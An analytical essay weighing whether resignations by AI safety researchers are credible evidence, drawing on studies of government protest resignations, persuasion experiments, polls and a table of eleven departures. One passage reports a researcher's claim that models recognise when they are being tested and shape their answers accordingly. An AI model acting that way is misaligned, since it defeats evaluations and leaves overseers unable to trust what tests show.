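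Shapiro (1976), in *Book Review*, a law-journal essay on the book, reports that only 8.7% of the American officials who resigned did so in protest. Of those protesters, 3% regained a post as senior as the one they had left and 11.8% returned to government at all, compared with 20% and 35.8% of those who left quietly. In Britain, by contrast, 53.8% of those who resigned went public, and 45.2% of them later held an equal or higher post, compared with 41.7% of those who left quietly.

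Weisband and Franck attributed the difference to the fact that a British cabinet minister who resigns keeps his seat in Parliament, and with it an income and a platform. They wanted the United States to amend its constitution so that cabinet members would come from Congress and keep their seats. By Spence's reasoning, Americans would then have heard more protests, but each would have been weaker evidence of sincerity because the protester would have risked less. Weisband and Franck could answer that the public would gain more from the additional information than it would lose from the weaker evidence.

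Safety researchers who resign are more like the British ministers than the American officials, because employers' demand for their skills gives them something to fall back on, roughly as a parliamentary seat does for a minister. Leike had a new job within two weeks, and Coxon has not ruled out going back to an AI company.

The survey's samples were small. The American figures are consistent with a group of 34 protesters, of whom four returned, one of them to an equal post. The British figures are consistent with 42 protesters and 36 quiet leavers, so the gap between 45.2% and 41.7% amounts to one or two people. Shapiro also pointed out that the survey could not explain anyone's career. An official might have failed to return because his party lost power, or because he was too disillusioned to want another post.

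Shapiro also doubted that protesters were more principled than people who left quietly, because someone who goes public wants to justify himself as well as to inform, and so may present the facts selectively. His example was Elliot Richardson, the attorney general who resigned in 1973 rather than dismiss Archibald Cox, the Watergate prosecutor. Few people knew that Richardson had spent the previous week helping the White House seek a compromise that would have limited Cox's access to evidence. Shapiro added that a president who cannot reply fully without revealing secrets may resort to discrediting the critic. AI companies have the same difficulty, since they cannot rebut a claim about an unreleased model without describing it.

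Protest resignations have become more common in Washington since then. *Should We Stay or Should We Go* (Clark, 2022) found that more than one hundred federal officials resigned on principle during Donald Trump's first administration. *Public servants with nearly 450 years of experience have resigned in protest*, by the watchdog group CREW, adds about 70 from the early months of his second. CREW compiled its list from resignation letters and press reports, and included people who left after being asked to do something they thought illegal or contrary to their oath. At least 19 of them had been at their agencies for ten years or more. The 70 are about one in 30,000 of the more than two million federal civilian employees, a much lower rate than at the frontier AI companies in 2026. But most civil servants never receive an order they think is illegal, while anyone at an AI company can object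 to the whole enterprise.

### A model of who quits

Weisband and Franck hoped that protest would change policy, whereas *Quitting in Protest* (Cameron and de Figueiredo, 2020) examines who would resign if doing so would not change it. Its mathematical model has a president and a civil servant, and two periods with an election between them. Each player can work on a policy proposal, and more effort makes success more likely. The president then chooses which policy to adopt, and the civil servant either helps carry it out or quits. The government goes ahead with the policy in either case.

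A civil servant who quits gains "clean hands". She still dislikes a bad policy, but less than if she had to implement it herself. In exchange, she gives up the chance to shape policy in the second period. Civil servants who care only about their pay never quit over policy. Among the rest, those who quit are mostly moderates. Those furthest from the president may stay because a friendlier successor would let them do a great deal. A very moderate official under a friendly president may also stay, hoping to soften a policy later.

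This contradicts Hirschman's expectation that the people who care most leave first. The difference comes from the election, because an official with extreme views has a reason to wait if the other party may soon take power. An employee of an AI company has no date on which she can expect a new chief executive, so under the model, the most committed dissenters there have little reason to stay. Even in government the evidence is mixed, since earlier studies that Cameron and de Figueiredo cite found that departures after a change of party rose most among officials whose views were furthest from the new president's.

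The model is still useful because it explains why staying doesn't show how frightened someone is. The most worried staff may stay because they expect a better chance to act, which is the reason Marks gave, so it is a mistake to infer, as people sometimes do, that the danger isn't serious because they haven't left.

Cameron and de Figueiredo also assume that people who quit drop out of policy-making, which is often untrue. *Quitting in Protest, but to Where?*, a 2026 conference paper based on LinkedIn profiles, reports that officials who care about policy leave disproportionately for non-profits, where they continue to influence it. Brundage and Kokotajlo took a similar path by setting up non-profits.

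### Speaking against one's own interest

Psychologists have tested whether people believe a speaker more when he seems to be arguing against his own interest. In a 1966 experiment, Elaine Walster, Elliot Aronson and Darcy Abrahams gave school pupils an interview with either a prosecutor or a convicted criminal, who argued that the courts should have more power or less. The criminal persuaded hardly anyone when he argued for weaker courts, but he was at least as persuasive as the prosecutor when he argued for stronger ones. In 1978, Alice Eagly, Wendy Wood and Shelly Chaiken similarly found that readers thought a speaker less biased, and were more persuaded, when he took a position they wouldn't have expected from his background or audience.

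These results suggest that an AI researcher should be more convincing than a campaigner who has always opposed the technology, because readers expect her to defend her field. She has this advantage whether or not she resigns, but it should be largest while she still works for the company she is criticising, as Hubinger did. Once she leaves, and especially if she joins a group that campaigns against AI, readers will expect her to criticise it.

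Both experiments are decades old and used short texts on subjects unlike this one. In a larger, more recent but less closely related experiment, *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, Horne (2024) showed 2,049 people online information with warnings from the social media platform, other users, fact checkers or an AI system. Every kind of warning reduced trust in false information. The AI's warnings worked modestly better than the others, mainly among people who distrusted news organisations. The source of a warning therefore mattered less than whether there was one at all. But participants were judging content already in front of them, whereas a departing researcher asks people to accept a prediction.

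No published survey appears to ask whether people trust researchers who have left AI companies, but polls have found widespread distrust of the companies and their leaders. According to TechSpot, CNBC asked people aged 18 to 34 whether they trusted nine technology leaders to act responsibly on AI, and at least 65% distrusted each one. In September 2026, The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, in which 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm. The poll ended 12 days after Coxon resigned. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported a survey of 2,051 adults from that same week, in which people tended to doubt that the companies would manage AI responsibly by themselves.

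People are receptive to a critic of an industry they distrust, but her resignation cannot change many minds if most of them already agree with her. The evidence that moved the earlier reader from 20% to 27% would move someone who already thinks it 75% likely that a company is neglecting a danger to only about 82%. Most people also already support rules. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found at the end of September that 86% of Americans wanted independent safety standards for AI companies.

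### The cases side by side

The table compares the eleven main cases by the features that ought to make a departure more convincing. Where it is unclear what someone gave up by leaving, they have not made it public.

| Who left | Role | Price paid | Specificity | Confirmation by others | Observable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, Google, 2023 | Vice president and leading scientist | Small, since he was ready to retire | General, about the whole field | Many scientists and chief executives signed a similar warning | World news; no known change at Google |
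| Brundage, OpenAI, 2024 | Senior policy adviser | A senior post; equity unclear | Moderate; did not list the gaps he saw | Little | Founded an institute that backed Illinois's audit law |
| Leike, OpenAI, 2024 | Head of alignment | Risked his equity; soon joined a competitor | Moderate; named a shortage of computing power | Anonymous colleagues confirmed the shortage | Public reply from OpenAI's leaders; senators' questions |
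| Sutskever, OpenAI, 2024 | Co-founder and chief scientist | Little at the time of leaving | None; praised the company | Not applicable | None traceable to his statement |
| Kokotajlo, OpenAI, 2024 | Governance researcher | Expected to lose about $1.7 million but kept it | High on exit terms, lower on safety | Leaked documents | OpenAI dropped most non-disparagement clauses |
| Sharma, Anthropic, 2026 | Led a safeguards research team | Unclear | General | Colleagues praised his work | Wide coverage; no known change |
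| Hitzig, OpenAI, 2026 | Researcher on pricing and safety policy | Unclear | High; one decision and three alternatives | The advertising plan was public | OpenAI extended the advertisements |
| Turner, Google DeepMind, 2026 | Alignment researcher | Left with no job to go to | High; one contract and a full alternative | Press reports of the contract; other resignations | Contract remains |
| Coxon, Anthropic, 2026 | Pretraining researcher | Unvested Anthropic equity; kept OpenAI shares | Low on company conduct | Two serving safety leaders | Record audience; reactions from politicians and rival executives |
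| Robinson, OpenAI, 2026 | Led safety reports on new models | Unclear | High on incidents, lower on remedies | OpenAI had reported its incidents | Public reply; no known change |
| Zarkesh, Anthropic, 2026 | Researcher | Unclear | Moderate; criticised a published policy | The policy change was public | Too recent to judge |

The price column is the weakest because a sacrifice adds credibility only if the audience knows about it, and in most of these cases outsiders do not know what the leaver gave up. Even Kokotajlo's sacrifice became public only by chance.

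Kokotajlo's case is also the only one in which the company dropped the practice that those who left had complained about. His complaint was specific, and documents proved it. But Hitzig's and Turner's complaints were just as specific, and OpenAI and Google continued the practices they had criticized. A precise claim lets people check whether a company has acted, but it doesn't give the company any more reason to act.

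Someone who has not yet left may achieve more than someone who has, provided the employer badly wants to keep him. According to Brown University, Ronald Reagan's administration planned lie detector tests for officials with access to highly classified information. George Shultz, the secretary of state, told reporters that the day the government told him it did not trust him would be the day he left. The White House quickly backed down. Shultz's threat was credible, and the administration could easily drop the plan.

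### Reasons to doubt a leaver

The common suspicion that warnings about AI advertise it fits only one of two claims that leavers often make together. Saying that the technology will soon be immensely powerful helps sales, so readers should discount it when the speaker would profit, but saying that a company is handling the technology badly does not. Coxon made both claims. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, he also made a less famous remark of the second kind, that models now recognise when researchers are testing them and take this into account in their answers. A company hoping to reassure customers would not choose to publicise that. The remark also comes from his own work, and other laboratories can check it.

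Keeping equity can make a speaker more or less credible. Someone who has sold or given up her shares has no reason to flatter the company, but she also loses nothing if she exaggerates. Someone who keeps them, as Coxon kept his in OpenAI, may lose money if the warning succeeds, so by the logic of the 1966 experiment he should be more persuasive. But Coxon was ridiculed, which suggests that people judge a critic on whether his actions match his words. His early departure from Anthropic is better evidence of sincerity, since someone mainly interested in money could have waited two more months. The Free Press Journal, citing Axios, contrasts him with people who left earlier, especially from Google, typically after years in the job and with their equity already vested.

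When a researcher resigns, speaks out and then takes a new job, she may have spoken out to get it. One test is whether the employer would have hired her if she had kept quiet. Anthropic would surely have wanted Leike, a leading alignment researcher, even without his thread about OpenAI. A campaigning organisation is more likely to hire someone because of her public statement. So although a non-profit job usually pays less, taking one is weaker evidence that she was sincere than it seems.

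Professional publicity is a more recent worry. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* summarises an investigation by Pirate Wires, a publication that covers Silicon Valley. Pirate Wires reported that DEY., a communications firm whose clients have included well-known critics of AI, helped to arrange Coxon's media appearances. Its evidence came from two people familiar with the matter and an email in which the firm tried to book him for an interview on 9 September, the day after he resigned. Fox News presenter Bret Baier asked Coxon whether he had worked with third parties on his campaign, and Coxon answered "Not at all". Neither he nor the firm immediately responded to Pirate Wires.

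A person with an urgent warning has good reason to hire a publicist, so doing so is not a sign of insincerity. But if the report is accurate, his denial was a false statement about a small matter. Readers would then be right to trust him less, because nobody can check his main claims and they have to rely on his word. Pirate Wires did not dispute what he said about the danger.

Finally, resignations may mean less as they become more common. Robinson called his own announcement a cliché and, according to Mint, wrote that he was joining "a parade of former colleagues". A tenth departure adds credibility only if it is independent of the other nine. In the illustrative company of 2,000, a reader should expect two public departures a year if all is well and six if the company is neglecting a danger. Exactly six would be about 13 times likelier in the second case, so it would raise her estimate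 of the probability of neglect from 20% to about 77%. Exactly two would lower it from 20% to about 4%.

That calculation assumes that people decide separately. If one person's exit encourages the next, six departures could reflect one person's grudge and five people who found it easier to leave after someone else had. People who leave do notice one another. Robinson wrote that he agreed with other recently departed staff, so his exit should count for less than a fully independent one. His years overseeing OpenAI's safety reports add more credibility than his being one of several people to leave. His reputation for pragmatism, which Matias vouched for, also helps, because a person who rarely protests is less likely to be one of the employees who would have left loudly anyway.

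Repeated resignations can keep their force. George Kenney left the State Department in 1992 over American policy in Bosnia, and three more young diplomats, Marshall Harris, Jon Western and Stephen Walker, followed him. According to The Intercept (2017), each resignation shocked Washington. Few diplomats dealt with that region, so four resignations were hard to put down to chance. The four also objected to the same policy, whereas those who left AI companies in 2026 objected to advertising, a military contract, poor engineering and the AI race itself.

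### Sincere people can be wrong

What a researcher gives up by resigning is mostly evidence that she is sincere. Kokotajlo was ready to lose most of his family's wealth, so it is very hard to doubt that he believed his forecasts. But his sacrifice was no evidence that they were right, and he now predicts a later date for AGI. His complaint about OpenAI's exit papers was correct, and would have been correct even if he had been a shameless self-promoter.

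Evidence that a departing employee is honest does more to support her account of what happened at the company than her predictions about AI. She can observe that managers refused a request, that a contract contains a clause or that nobody has written a plan, so if she is honest, there is little left to doubt except her memory. She cannot observe whether AI will kill everyone by the end of the decade. Working on the models gives her some sense of how fast they are improving, but she knows no more than an outsider about how governments will respond, and colleagues with the same experience disagree with her.

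Even after people believe a warning, there is a third step before it has any effect. *The sirens of the AI apocalypse* (Mudd, 2026) discusses the philosopher Günther Anders, who argued after Hiroshima that people can now build things whose consequences they can't imagine. They may accept that everyone could die, but not feel the moral weight of it. Mudd writes that people can picture nuclear war as a mushroom cloud, while losing control of a superintelligence is an abstraction that nobody has experienced. She was answering a New York Times editorial, published after Coxon's exit, which argued that society can restrain a dangerous invention once it decides to.

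The polls are compatible with her view, but they don't prove it. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults for Politico within a week of Coxon's posts. Some 63% thought there was at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, yet only 48% wanted to pause its development. Perhaps some of those who saw the risk had not fully taken in what they were agreeing to. But CBS News found that most Americans also think their country must develop AI faster than China, and someone who believes that can take the warning seriously and still oppose a pause.
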